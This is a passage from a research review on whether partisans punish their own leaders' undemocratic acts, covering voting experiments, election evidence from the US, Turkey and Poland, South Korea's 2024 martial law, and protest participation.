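Hostility towards the other party made little difference. People with a one-standard-deviation wider gap in warmth towards the two parties were only 2 to 5 percentage points more likely to keep the governor in all six votes. Yeung also found that independents were slower than partisans to turn against a governor who began with the most severe violation, and takes this as evidence against Graham and Svolik's partisan double standard. But no Democrat or Republican in the survey judged a governor from the other party, so we can't tell from it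 whether they would have treated such a governor more harshly.

### One violation, and then the next election

In a Polish experiment that kept the opponent on the ballot, respondents barely punished their candidate for undemocratic acts (Jacob 2024, *Citizens as a democratic safeguard*). They first chose between candidates of Law and Justice, the governing party at the time, and the opposition Civic Coalition in an imaginary presidential runoff. They then learned whether their candidate had won. Some who had backed the winner read that he had refused to appoint members of another party to the Electoral Commission, and some who had backed the loser read that he had refused to concede. Everyone rated their candidate's conduct and said whether they would support him at the next election.

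This follows the order of events in real politics, where voters elect someone, see what he does, and can respond only at the next election. Respondents generally disapproved of what their own candidate had done, whether he had won or lost, but hardly any changed their vote. Politically informed people and those with liberal democratic views disapproved more strongly. The published article, *Citizens as a democratic safeguard* (2025), reports that no group of voters turned its disapproval into a different vote. That is good evidence that these voters saw the violation and accepted it.

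| | Yeung | Jacob |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | American state governor | Polish president |
| How respondents got their politician | The researcher assigned one who matched their views | They had just voted for him |
| Violations | Six | One |
| How they could punish him | A recall vote after each act, with no opponent | A vote for the other party's candidate at the next election |
| Result | About 21 points more voted for recall at least once | Little or no change in the vote |

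The choice of opponent probably explains much of the difference, since most voters who deserted their party's candidate in Aarslew's experiment also avoided the other party. But the two experiments differ in other ways too. Jacob's respondents may have been waiting for a second violation, or defending a choice they had just made. Polish voters removed Law and Justice from government in 2023 after eight years of violations, which at least shows that one experiment with one violation does not settle how a country will vote after years of them. An experiment that used Yeung's six acts and put an opponent from the other party on the ballot would separate these explanations.

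### When a leader moves faster than elections come round

The hypothetical governor in Yeung's experiment committed six violations over fifteen months and faced six votes. A real governor with a four-year term could commit all six before facing a single vote. He would then gain little by starting with mild acts, because roughly the same share of respondents had turned against the hypothetical governor by the sixth act, whatever the order. It would matter instead whether the election was still fair when it was held.

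Waiting is dangerous because each violation can make an incumbent harder to remove, as in a model by Luo and Przeworski that Grillo and colleagues describe. Suppose each violation adds 15 percentage points to the chance that he keeps power even after losing support. By the time the cautious voter turned against her governor, at the fourth mild violation, he would have a 60 percent chance of staying in power anyway. Waiting was a reasonable way for her to learn his intentions, but it left her much less able to act on what she learned.

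A leader who moves quickly can't use small steps to disguise a violation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that democratic institutions and their defenders are better prepared for obvious threats, such as a violent takeover, than for changes that look legal, which leave them divided over whether there is a threat. Given that argument and Yeung's results, a sudden and severe violation should alarm more of a leader's own supporters than a gradual one.

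Voters' alarm is of little use if they can't vote in time. Abels, Huttunen and colleagues (2024), in *Dodging the autocratic bullet*, argue that democracies usually erode slowly but can collapse quickly once they pass a threshold. Hitler established a one-party dictatorship within months of becoming chancellor. If a leader can secure his position between two elections, it matters little how many of his supporters would vote against him at the second. Judges, legislators, officials and soldiers would have to stop him, or citizens would have to act outside elections, at far greater risk than Yeung or Jacob asked participants to imagine.

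## Have voters punished undemocratic politicians in real elections?

In May 2017, the day before Montana's special election for its only seat in the House of Representatives, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter from *The Guardian* who had repeatedly asked him about health care. The next morning, Montana's three main newspapers withdrew their endorsements. Gianforte still won, with 50.2 percent of the vote to 44.1 percent for the Democrat, Rob Quist.

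The result doesn't show how much the assault hurt Gianforte's vote, because nobody knows how he would have done without it. But the timing of the assault allowed Graham and Svolik to estimate the effect. About 70 percent of Montana's registered voters use absentee ballots, and officials had already received 92.5 percent of those ballots when Gianforte attacked the reporter. Nearly all absentee voters had therefore voted before the assault, while election-day voters could hear about it first.

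### What the assault cost in Montana

Absentee voters and election-day voters may have different politics, so a direct comparison of how they voted would be misleading. Graham and Svolik instead compared how much each group had changed since the House election of November 2016, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among election-day voters) − (change among absentee voters)

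Suppose the Republican share fell from 56 to 52 percent among absentee voters and from 60 to 52.4 percent among election-day voters (these figures are invented). The 4-point fall among absentee voters reflects changes other than the assault, such as the candidates. The share fell 7.6 points among election-day voters, and the extra 3.6 points are the estimated effect of the assault.

Only five of Montana's 56 counties counted absentee and election-day ballots separately in both elections, which left 87 precincts to study. The assault reduced Gianforte's share of the two-party vote among election-day voters in these precincts by an estimated 3.6 percentage points. The loss was largest in politically mixed precincts and smaller in more Republican ones. In some of the most Republican precincts, his election-day vote held up better than his absentee vote.

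The estimate assumes that both groups' voting would have changed in the same way without the assault. This is uncertain because the election-day voters were partly different people in the two elections. Montanans were switching to absentee voting, which rose from 65.4 percent of ballots in 2016 to 73.1 percent in 2017. Graham and Svolik adjusted for this trend and for voters' age and whether they lived in a city. They could not observe individuals, so they could not tell whether the Republicans who deserted Gianforte stayed home or voted for Quist.

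Gianforte won 53.2 percent of the two-party vote. By a rough calculation, the assault lowered his overall share by about one point, because only about 27 percent of voters cast their ballots on election day, after it happened. Without it, he would have received about 54.2 percent. If everyone had voted after the assault and reacted as the election-day voters did, he would have received 50.6 percent, which is too close to 50 to conclude that he would still have won.

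The assault is an imperfect stand-in for an undemocratic act. Graham and Svolik treat it as a sign of how little Gianforte respected the free press, but they accept that voters may instead have punished him because they thought it made him unfit for office. In their survey, voters punished personal misconduct more than undemocratic acts, so an equally well-publicized attack on press freedom without the violence might have lost him fewer votes. But some people probably voted before hearing the news, which would make the estimate too low.

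### Republicans who denied the 2020 result

The 2022 midterms more closely match the violations in the experiments, because many Republican candidates publicly denied that Donald Trump had lost in 2020. Malzahn and Hall (2024), in *Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms*, examined races for governor, senator, attorney general and secretary of state. They combined lists from a pro-democracy organization and two news outlets and found 52 deniers among the Republican candidates in 42 states.

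In 20 states, election deniers and other Republicans appeared on the same ballot, so the same electorate voted on both on the same day. The deniers' share of the vote was 3.2 percentage points lower. The gap was between 2.0 and 4.5 points under other definitions and methods.

A gap of that size can decide a close race. In 20 of the statewide races that Malzahn and Hall studied, the winner had less than 53 percent of the two-party vote, and many of these were in presidential swing states. In Wisconsin, one of those states, the Republican candidate for governor, Tim Michels, had threatened to dismantle the commission that runs elections. He lost, and he did worse than every other major-party candidate for statewide office there, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute.

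The 3.2 points may not all be a penalty for denying the result. Deniers may also have been less experienced or more extreme than other Republicans, and voters could have rejected them for that. The estimate could also be too low, because comparing deniers with other Republicans would miss any votes both groups lost if Trump's refusal to concede turned voters against the party in general.

### Why House Republicans did not pay

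In races for the House of Representatives, Malzahn and Hall found no gap between deniers and other Republicans, and their confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 0.6 points. Bartels and Carnes (2023), in *House Republicans were rewarded for supporting Donald Trump's 'stop the steal' efforts*, found a similar result using members' votes in early 2021 on whether to accept the electoral votes of Arizona and Pennsylvania, impeach Trump, and create a commission to investigate the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Members who had supported Trump did neither better nor worse than other Republicans when they faced a Democrat in 2022.

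Politicians who supported Trump benefited at other stages. They were less likely to lose a primary or retire, and more likely to run unopposed in the general election or seek higher office. Bartels and Carnes, quoted in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current politics, say that "primary voters and the party establishment" punished politicians who opposed Trump. They use "establishment" to mean local officials, donors and interest groups, who can encourage a challenger or abandon an incumbent.

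Of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump, four retired, four lost their primaries to candidates he had endorsed, and only two kept their seats, according to Beckham's *Retrospective*. Tom Rice of South Carolina lost his primary by more than 25 points, according to Axios' *Impeachment Republicans dwindle* (2022). Peter Meijer of Michigan lost even though he heavily outspent his opponent, John Gibbs. House Democrats had helped Gibbs because they expected him to be easier to beat in November, and the Democratic candidate did win the seat.

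The two studies therefore agree about House general elections and otherwise describe different contests. Malzahn and Hall suggest that voters may care more about election denial in a governor or secretary of state, who has direct power over elections. Many House districts are also safe for one party, so the general election poses little danger there. A simple formula shows why a member may care more about the primary:

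chance of keeping the seat = chance of winning the primary × chance of winning the general election

Suppose a Republican has a 98 percent chance of winning his primary if he backs Trump and a one-in-three chance if he opposes Trump. The second figure is the success rate of the six Republicans who voted for impeachment and ran again. In a safe seat, where his chance in the general election is 95 percent either way, he has a 93 percent chance of keeping the seat if he backs Trump and a 32 percent chance if he opposes him. In a competitive seat, suppose backing Trump lowers his chance in the general election from 60 to 40 percent. He is still more likely to keep the seat if he backs Trump, by 39 percent to 20 percent.

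Most Republicans could avoid this choice by neither denying the result nor voting to impeach. Malzahn and Hall estimated that candidates who denied the result did about 2 points better than other Republicans in statewide primaries, but the margin of error was much larger than that. In Georgia, Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger easily beat a denier in his primary. Republican primary voters seem to have punished active opposition to Trump far more reliably than they rewarded denial.

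Good Authority reports that 127 of the 139 House Republicans who voted against certifying the 2020 result ran for re-election, and almost all won. Many of them had safe seats, so their wins are weak evidence of what voters thought of the violation, but they do show that these members had little reason to regret it.

### State legislators and the most visible acts

Voters may also have failed to punish violations because they never heard about them. Porter, Harden and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Consequences of Elite Action Against Elections*, using data on 3,115 Republican state legislators. Some had spread false claims about the 2020 election online. Others had acted offline, for example by signing letters asking to decertify the results, and sixteen had been at the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The researchers weighted the legislators who had done none of these things to resemble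 those who had on traits such as ideology, seniority and earlier election results.

Republican legislators who had acted online or offline were no less likely than other Republicans to win their next primary. Those who had been at the Capitol were 8 percentage points less likely to win, although incumbents almost always win these primaries. Among legislators who reached the general election, none of the three groups did noticeably worse than other Republicans.

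News coverage may explain the difference. In January 2021, more than 30 percent of the text in articles about the legislators at the Capitol concerned election denial. Articles about the others mentioned it hardly more than articles about legislators who had done nothing, often because the others' names appeared only in long lists of signatories. Porter and colleagues worry that voters and parties punish conspicuous acts but not quieter ones that may do as much harm.

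That pattern is plausible, but the evidence that voters punished the legislators who were at the Capitol is thin. With at most sixteen people in the group, 8 percentage points is about one legislator. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that most of the study's estimates are not statistically significant, but argue that their data cover every legislator involved, so the estimates describe what happened to them. This is reasonable as a description, but one extra defeat could easily have had another cause. The evidence is stronger that voters imposed almost no punishment in hundreds of less visible cases.

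### Did January 6 weaken loyalty to the party?

Some Republicans distanced themselves from their party after the January 6 attack without waiting for an election. Eady, Hjorth and Dinesen (2022), in *Do Violent Protests Affect Expressions of Party Identity?*, tracked the profiles of about 117,000 American Twitter users who had described themselves with partisan words such as "Republican", "MAGA" or "Democrat". In the three weeks after the attack, 7 percent of the Republicans removed all such words, compared with 1 percent of the Democrats. In the three weeks before it, about 0.5 percent of each group had done so.

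Trump's defeat can't easily explain this, because only 2 percent of Republicans had removed their labels after the November election. The change also lasted. Only 6 percent of those who removed their labels in the first week had restored them by mid-March.

Some users who deleted the labels from their profiles may have kept their views, though, and hidden them because being openly Republican had become embarrassing. Eady and colleagues could not rule this out. The drop was smaller when they counted only the word "Republican", so part of it came from users distancing themselves from Trump. Most Republicans, 93 percent, kept their labels, although people who advertise their party are probably more committed than most.

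Surveys taken around the January 6 attack produced mixed results. *Do Violations of Democratic Norms Change Political Attitudes?* (2023) used a survey of 900 employed people that happened to be running from January 5 to 9. Those who answered just after the attack were about 10 percentage points less likely to call themselves Republicans than those who answered before it, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Dolan (2024), in *January 6 quasi-experiment reveals limited impact of anti-democratic actions on Republican Party*, describes research that found little effect on party loyalty.

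Any damage from January 6 was too small or too brief to stop Trump from winning the Republican nomination and the presidency in 2024. That result doesn't show how voters judged January 6, because they were also choosing between the parties' records on prices and immigration. The Montana method would not work here because there was no large group of voters who had not yet heard about the attack.

### Istanbul votes twice

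The 2019 mayoral election in Istanbul comes closer to a natural experiment, because the same candidates faced the same electorate twice in three months. On March 31, the opposition's Ekrem İmamoğlu beat Binali Yıldırım of the governing Justice and Development Party (AKP) by about 13,000 votes. The AKP appealed. According to CSIS's *Erdogan Loses Istanbul*, Turkey's election board confirmed İmamoğlu's victory after a recount, but on May 6, after he had moved into the mayor's office, it ordered a new election. He won that election on June 23 by more than 800,000 votes.

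Relatively few supporters of the governing AKP seem to have switched sides in the rerun. The Turkish polling company KONDA estimated that 3.5 percent of AKP voters chose İmamoğlu, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. Many people nevertheless saw the result as a revolt by the government's own voters. Analysts told Al-Monitor (2019), a news site that covers the Middle East, that many AKP supporters had switched because their party refused to accept defeat.

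The margin grew by about 790,000 votes. KONDA estimated that 1 to 2 percent of all votes moved from Yıldırım to İmamoğlu, which is roughly 90,000 to 170,000 of some 8.7 million valid votes. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so switching accounts for between 175,000 and 350,000 of the increase. Turnout among AKP voters also fell by 3.7 percent, which would account for about another 150,000.

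The remainder must have come from people who had stayed at home, voted for a smaller party or spoiled their ballot in March. Invalid votes fell from 3 to 1.7 percent. İmamoğlu's campaign had hoped to win over the 1.7 million people who hadn't voted in March, most of whom the Middle East Institute described as disgruntled AKP supporters. But turnout rose only from 83.8 to 84.4 percent, so few of them can have voted in the rerun unless many March voters stayed at home.

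The government therefore did lose votes among its own supporters, through both switching and abstention, though only a small minority switched. Because the race began almost level, these losses were more than enough to defeat Yıldırım. But İmamoğlu would probably have won the rerun without them, since he had already won in March. And some AKP voters may have deserted because of the economy, or to back the likely winner, rather than because the board had annulled the election.

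### National elections in Turkey and Poland

Four years later, the AKP's leader, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, won re-election with 52.2 percent of the vote in a runoff, almost the same share as in 2018 (52.6 percent). The small defection seen in Istanbul had not spread nationwide. The stakes are also higher in a national election than in a mayoral race, where an AKP supporter could protest against her party without removing it from government.

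In Poland, President Andrzej Duda, backed by the governing Law and Justice party, won re-election in 2020 with 51 percent of the vote. The party lost power in the 2023 parliamentary election, but official results suggest that losing its own voters was not the main reason. Its vote fell 5 percent, from about 8.05 million in 2019 to 7.64 million in 2023, while turnout rose from 61.7 to 74.4 percent and the other parties gained about 3.5 million votes.

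| | 2019 | 2023 | 2023 if the other parties had gained no votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and Justice votes, in millions | 8.05 | 7.64 | 7.64 |
| Votes for all others, in millions | 10.42 | 13.96 | 10.42 |
| Law and Justice share, in percent | 43.6 | 35.4 | 42.3 |

The last column shows that the party's net loss of votes would by itself have reduced its share by only 1.3 points. The other 6.9 points of its decline came from growth in other parties' votes. But these are net figures, so the table would look the same if Law and Justice had lost a million supporters to other parties and attracted 600,000 people who had not voted before. To measure defection directly, researchers need surveys that followed the same voters from one election to the next.

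The Polish result is compatible with Jacob's experiment, in which voters disapproved of their own candidate's violation but hardly any switched. A government can lose even if nearly all its supporters stay, as long as enough other people decide to vote. Voters can still defend democracy this way, although many Poles also had strong feelings about abortion and rising prices. But this doesn't require partisans to turn against their own side, as Graham and Svolik's version of the self-enforcing theory does.

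### Does public support for democracy restrain governments?

Elections can only show how voters respond to violations that politicians have committed. If a leader holds back because they expect to lose votes, voters have nothing to punish. Jacob looked for this kind of restraint in about 100 democracies between 1990 and 2019.

Jacob focused on anti-pluralist governing parties, meaning those that demonize opponents, reject democratic pluralism, disregard minority rights or tolerate political violence. In earlier research he cites, 29 percent of democracies declined in the year after electing or re-electing an anti-pluralist government, compared with 4 percent of those with other governments. He expected anti-pluralist governments to do less damage where the public strongly supports democracy, because they would fear losing votes or provoking protests.

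In simplified form, his model is

decline = *a* + *bG* + *cS* + *d*(*G* × *S*)

*G* measures how anti-pluralist the government is, and *S* measures public support for democracy. Jacob estimated *S* from 4.7 million survey answers. The decline is the fall in a country's score on an expert index of liberal democracy, with years of improvement counted as zero. If *d* is negative, an anti-pluralist government does less damage where public support for democracy is higher.

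Jacob found that *d* was negative after he accounted for permanent differences between countries and for each country's recent backsliding, polarization and wealth. The result held under many changes to the model, although it became weaker when he left out the countries with the steepest declines, such as Hungary, Brazil and Venezuela. He found no consistent sign that support for democracy kept anti-pluralist parties out of government, or that these parties reduced that support once in office.

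This makes ordinary survey questions about democracy more useful than Svolik's criticism might suggest. People give up nothing by endorsing democracy in a survey, but a government may still be able to judge from their answers how much resistance to expect. Puzzlingly, though, the measure showed weaker support for democracy in the United States in 2019 than in Venezuela, and it showed support rising in Venezuela and Bolivia while their governments were weakening democracy. The evidence is also observational, and the same history that produced a public committed to democracy may have produced independent judges who restrained the government.

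### How well do the experiments predict elections?

The vote penalties in American elections are about the size that the more realistic experiments would suggest. Malzahn and Hall point out that their gap resembles Graham and Svolik's survey estimates. The penalty was 3.2 points for election deniers, 3.6 for Gianforte and 3.5 in the survey's most realistic contests. These figures are so close partly by luck, because the survey figure has a wide margin of error and the other two measure different acts in different electorates.

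The experiments are better at predicting where punishment will be weak. In them, voters punish a violator less when they strongly prefer the violator's side, and Gianforte lost the least support where Republicans were strongest. The lack of a penalty in House races may have the same cause, though it could also be because House members have less power over elections than statewide officials do.

The experiments are worse at predicting primaries. When Graham and Svolik paired two candidates from the same party, even strong partisans preferred the one who had not committed a democratic violation. But in 2022, Republican primary voters removed several members of Congress for trying to hold Trump responsible for such a violation. The hypothetical primaries had no popular leader telling voters which candidate was loyal, and no donors or local officials who sided with him. An experiment could add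 a leader's endorsement to the candidates' profiles and measure how much of the penalty for a violation remains.

Forced-choice experiments also leave out turnout, which mattered in both Istanbul and Poland. A violation may bring out opponents who would otherwise not have voted, so even an accurate estimate of how many partisans defect can lead to a wrong prediction of who wins.

Evidence from real elections has its own bias, because politicians choose when to break the rules. If they do so mainly where they expect to get away with it, the violations we observe will be the ones voters punish least. In an experiment, a computer assigns violations to candidates whether their positions are competitive or hopeless, so researchers can estimate how voters would have punished an act that no politician dared to commit.

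## Do people take to the streets against their own side?

When a leader breaks a rule between elections, his supporters can disapprove, decide not to vote for him again, decide to vote for his opponent, or protest. They give up nothing by disapproving. Withholding a vote helps the other party a little, and voting for that party helps it twice as much. Protesting takes an afternoon and may be risky, but it doesn't require supporters to abandon their party. A voter can protest against her government's court bill in March and still vote for that government in October because she prefers its tax policy.

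A supporter who switches her vote gives up her party's policies (*P* in the earlier formula) and helps a party she dislikes (*D*). Neither consideration has to matter when she protests against a single bill, because the other party does not take office if the bill fails. Her decision depends more on how difficult or dangerous it is to protest (*c* in Fearon's game) and on whether she expects others to join her. Once the protesters demand that the leader leave office, *P* and *D* matter again.

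Evidence about one response is therefore a poor guide to the others. Hardly anyone switched votes in Jacob's Polish experiment, but Poles might still protest against their own party. Aarslew's experiment found a sharp fall in attachment to a cheating party, which doesn't show that Americans would protest.

Graham and Svolik's deterrent depends on the leader's own supporters defecting. In Fearon's game, any *k* protesters are enough, whichever party they vote for, so protest could in principle protect democracy even if none of the leader's supporters defected.

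### What people say they would do

Kaftan and Gessler, in *The Democracy I Like* (2024), asked about protest directly. In late 2020, they told 638 Germans and 651 Poles to imagine a government they had voted for and whose policies they supported. Respondents then read about three of its plans, in random order, each with a reason for it and some criticism. After each plan, they rated how likely they were to demonstrate against it, defend it to acquaintances, and vote for the government again, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 7 (highly likely).

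The table shows estimates for a German with average views about democracy, reading her first plan.

| The government plans to | Demonstrate against it | Defend it | Vote for the government again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban demonstrations against its plans | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Limit the courts' power to overturn unconstitutional decisions | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Carry out reforms that most people oppose | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

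Respondents objected more to the first two plans than to the third, which many people would not call undemocratic. The gaps are modest, at about half a point for demonstrating and slightly more for voting.

Willingness to vote for the government again and willingness to protest did not always change together. When the plan was to limit the courts, Poles were 0.37 points more willing than Germans to vote for the government again, but about equally willing to demonstrate. When the plan was to ban demonstrations, Poles were 0.30 points more willing than Germans to demonstrate, but no less willing to vote for the government. For the court plan, each extra unit on a scale of authoritarian views raised willingness to vote for the government again by 0.65 points but lowered willingness to demonstrate by only 0.29.

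The experiment can't show whether party mattered, because every respondent imagined a government of her own choosing and none judged the same plan from a government she opposed. It also included no harmless plan for comparison, so we can't tell how much a violation adds to people's willingness to protest.

How much respondents valued the institution under threat did matter. Those who had rated its importance to democracy at 6 or 7 out of 7 were by far the most likely to object, while those who had rated it 5 or lower differed little from one another. Kaftan and Gessler also reminded half of the respondents that future governments might benefit from the plan too. They had expected this to increase resistance, but it made no difference.

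A score of 4 for demonstrating does not commit anyone to protesting, and the researchers hesitate to interpret the middle of the scale. Their conference paper, *Resisting democratic backsliding* (Gessler and Kaftan), seems to use the same experiment and gives a more pessimistic preliminary reading. Government supporters hesitated to re-elect the government or defend its plan, but were "rarely moved to protest". The government's stated reason for the plan affected them more than how critics worded their objections.

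Most newer studies of willingness to protest don't test whether people will protest against their own side. In *The Effect of Politicization on Protest Participation in Non-Democracies*, Susanszky and Borbáth (2025) ran an experiment in Hungary in August 2024 on whether people become more or less willing to join a protest when it becomes part of a wider political conflict. They examined perceived risk, the belief that protest can achieve something, and public support as possible reasons for a change. All three could also affect a government's own voters. A direct test would assign the government's party at random, include a harmless plan for comparison, and record who signs up for a real demonstration.

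### South Korea's night of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea at 10:23 p.m. on December 3, 2024. His decree banned all political activity, including parliament's, and restricted the press. *Short-Lived Martial Law Deepens South Korea's Political Crisis* (Pietrewicz, 2024) reports that about 1,500 soldiers had orders that included seizing parliament and arresting party leaders. Few violations in the experiments are nearly as severe.

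Resistance began on Yoon's own side within half an hour. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's conservative People Power Party (PPP), attacked the decision at around 10:45 p.m. and promised to stop it (Lee 2024, *Yoon's Failed Political Coup and South Korea's Mounting Crisis*). Han was on the list of people to arrest, so he had personal reasons to resist as well as principled ones.

The Speaker of parliament climbed a wall to get into the building, while unarmed citizens and parliamentary staff confronted armed soldiers and police. Enough lawmakers got past the cordon to hold a vote, and all 190 of them, including 18 from the PPP, voted to lift martial law. It had lasted about three hours by Lee's count, although the cabinet did not formally lift it until shortly before dawn.

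The lawmakers and the crowd deserve some credit for preventing a complete takeover, although *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* suggests that only the soldiers' self-restraint prevented it. If everyone had stayed at home, the soldiers would have had nobody to hold back from. But troops willing to shoot could probably have stopped the vote, and AI-controlled forces might not hesitate as these soldiers did. We also can't tell how many of Yoon's own voters were in the crowd, because there is no record of how the people there had voted.

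Removing Yoon took longer. The first impeachment vote failed on December 7 after PPP members boycotted it. Five days later, Yoon defended the decree as an attempt to protect the nation from an opposition he called "a monster" (Stars and Stripes, 2024). Parliament impeached him on December 14 with 204 of 300 votes, four more than the required two-thirds. The opposition held 192 seats, so at least 12 of the votes came from the PPP. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

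In February 2026, a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and the special counsel has again asked for the death penalty. The appeals court is due to rule on January 26, 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Yoon still maintains that he only meant to warn the opposition against abusing its power in parliament. In July, ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had upheld a separate seven-year sentence. He received that sentence for using the presidential security service to obstruct his arrest, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

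### Did such a blatant violation overcome party loyalty?

Yeung's results suggest that a sudden, severe violation should turn more of a leader's own supporters against him than a gradual one. In Frederiksen's five-country experiment, which included South Koreans, respondents were no more lenient toward violators from parties they liked.

Most of the PPP's supporters did not respond to martial law in this way. The Korea Times' *Yoon's approval rating sinks to all-time low of 11%* (2024) reported on a Gallup Korea poll of 1,002 adults, conducted a week after the decree, in which 75 percent of the public supported impeachment. Among PPP supporters, only 27 percent supported it and 66 percent opposed it.

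In that same poll, 85 percent of the public thought Yoon was doing a bad job, so at least 10 percent disapproved of him without wanting parliament to impeach him. In an earlier Gallup poll, from the week of the decree, around 40 percent of PPP supporters approved of his performance and around 40 percent disapproved, according to The Asia Business Daily.

Disillusioned voters might have stopped calling themselves PPP supporters, which would make the remaining supporters look more loyal than Yoon's voters as a whole. But this can explain only a little of their apparent loyalty, because the party's support had fallen just 3 points in a week, to 24 percent.

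Then conservatives rallied. By early January, support for impeachment had fallen to 64 percent and support for the PPP had risen to 34 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Support for Yoon's Impeachment Drops from 75% to 64%*. In late February, according to The Korea Herald, 59 percent of the public supported impeachment and 35 percent opposed it, but among PPP supporters 84 percent opposed it.

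The December and February figures for PPP supporters cover different groups, because the party grew in between. Expressing both as shares of the public roughly corrects for this. In December, PPP supporters who opposed impeachment made up 16 percent of the public (66 percent of 24). If the party still had 34 percent support in late February, supporters who opposed impeachment had grown to 29 percent of the public. That 13-point rise accounts for nearly all of the 14-point rise in the public's opposition to impeachment. Many conservatives must have changed their minds, unless those who were embarrassed to talk to pollsters in December had started answering again. The latter is possible, since only about 16 percent of the people Gallup contacted in January took part.

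Comparison with the previous impeachment weakens the idea that blatant violations overcome loyalty. President Park Geun-hye, also a conservative, lost office over a corruption scandal that emerged gradually in 2016. Support for impeaching her was 81 percent just before parliament voted and 77 percent three months later. Her party's support dropped from around 30 percent to 12. The president's party lost a far larger share of its supporters in this slower scandal, which involved no soldiers in parliament.

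The Asia Business Daily points to two differences that could explain this. First, the PPP stayed united against impeachment, whereas Park's party had split. Second, the favorite to succeed Yoon was Lee Jae-myung, whom Yoon had narrowly beaten in 2022 after a bitter campaign. Park's supporters could still hope to win the next election with a popular outsider. Conservatives could condemn Yoon's decree on the night without risking the presidency, but supporting impeachment probably meant handing it to Lee. With only two cases, we can't say which difference mattered more.

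Lee won the June 2025 election with 49.4 percent of the vote, less than 2 points above his 2022 result. The PPP's candidate got 41.2 percent, about 7 points less than Yoon had in 2022. Another 8.3 percent went to a former PPP leader who ran for a small conservative party. These are net changes, but they resemble Aarslew's finding that most people who desert their party avoid its main rival.

Some of Yoon's supporters also demonstrated for him, even after he tried to close parliament by force. On the first anniversary of the decree, they and Lee's supporters held rival rallies in Seoul, according to DW's *How divided is South Korea a year after martial law fiasco?* (2025).

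### Who marched in the United States and Israel

The "No Kings" protests against President Trump were among the largest in American history. Brookings' *How solidarity through intersectionality propels mobilization* (2026) puts attendance at more than 7 million in October 2025 and more than 8 million in March 2026. Crowds that size could in theory include many Trump voters.

Surveys of protests against Trump found few of his own voters in the crowds. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, and her team approached every fifth person at the October 2025 No Kings protest in Washington, and about three-quarters agreed to take part. Of these 348 participants, nearly 90 percent placed themselves on the left, according to Axios' *Your typical No Kings attendee in D.C., according to data* (2025). Brookings' *What the No Kings Day protest reveals about support for political violence* (2025)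 reports that they had mostly voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. Fisher's research also found that 93 percent of participants in the People's March of January 2025 had voted for Harris, according to Brookings' *What we learned from the People's March about attitudes toward political violence* (2025). That march took place two days before Trump's inauguration, so it can't show how his voters reacted to anything he did in his second term.

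Washington is one of the most Democratic cities in the country, so protests elsewhere may have drawn a more mixed crowd. *The Resistance Reaches into Trump Country*, from Harvard's Ash Center, found that more than half of the counties with protests from April to August 2025 had voted for Trump. But the county results don't show how the protesters themselves had voted. In Harlan County, Kentucky, where Trump won 88 percent of the vote, 20 to 30 people attended a protest in July, and all of them could easily have come from the 12 percent who didn't vote for him.

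A national survey seems to show more Republicans taking part than the crowd surveys do. In October 2025, YouGov found that 16 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans said they had attended a No Kings protest in the past year. The two parties are about the same size, so this would mean one Republican for every four Democrats. But the 4 percent represents only about 14 people, and a few careless answers could account for many of them. The survey also implies that 9 percent of adult citizens attended, or more than 20 million people, while organizers counted about 5 million in June and 7 million in October, and many people must have gone to both. The crowd surveys are therefore better evidence, despite where they were conducted.

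Few people who disapprove of the president's conduct go on to protest, according to a poll of 3,000 registered voters done for the protest organizers. The poll, Indivisible's *National Survey on No Kings 3 Protests* (2026), found that 57 percent agreed that the president was exceeding the constitutional limits of his authority, and 47 percent supported the protests. Twenty-seven percent said they were likely to attend a protest in the coming months, while 7 percent said they had attended the latest one in person. Among independents, 67 percent thought the president was exceeding his limits, but only about a fifth expected to protest. The drop from disapproval to attendance is more convincing because the organizers have an interest in high numbers.

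Israel's protests of 2023 were larger for the country's size and lasted longer. In January, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition proposed weakening the Supreme Court, and large crowds demonstrated every week until war began in October. Most accounts describe the marchers as mainly secular opponents of the coalition, but impressions of a crowd are weaker evidence than a survey of how its members had voted. The clearest break on the government's side came from Yoav Gallant, the defense minister and a member of Netanyahu's Likud party. In March he publicly called for a pause in the legislation, and Netanyahu announced his dismissal the next day. Huge crowds came out that night, unions called a general strike, and Netanyahu suspended the legislation.

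### Can opponents do it alone?

If a leader's supporters mostly stay home, protest can protect democracy only if his opponents are numerous enough. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that governments rarely survive when 3.5 percent of the population takes part in sustained nonviolent action, according to The Cause's *No Kings protesters are firing up a movement built to win*, a newsletter sympathetic to the protesters. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people, equal to roughly one in six 2024 Harris voters. About two-thirds that many people joined the March 2026 protests, few of them Trump voters.

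Opponents could therefore turn out enough people, but 8 million people protesting on one Saturday is not sustained action. The 3.5 percent figure also describes past campaigns and does not guarantee that a movement will succeed if it reaches that size. An elected leader with a loyal base may withstand protests more easily than a dictator whom most people dislike, because he can dismiss the protesters as the people who lost the election.

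His supporters may also turn against the protesters. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) models a public that spares rule-breakers and penalizes those who confront them. In the model, such a public can keep violations going even if democracy's defenders would win a direct contest with the rule-breakers. Topaz names partisan loyalty as only one possible reason for this behavior and acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether the people who spare violators also penalize their critics. Polls offer hints of this behavior among Republicans. In a YouGov poll reported by Mahoning Matters, 68 percent of Republicans opposed the June 2025 protests, and in the October survey, 52 percent thought most people at recent protests were professional activists.

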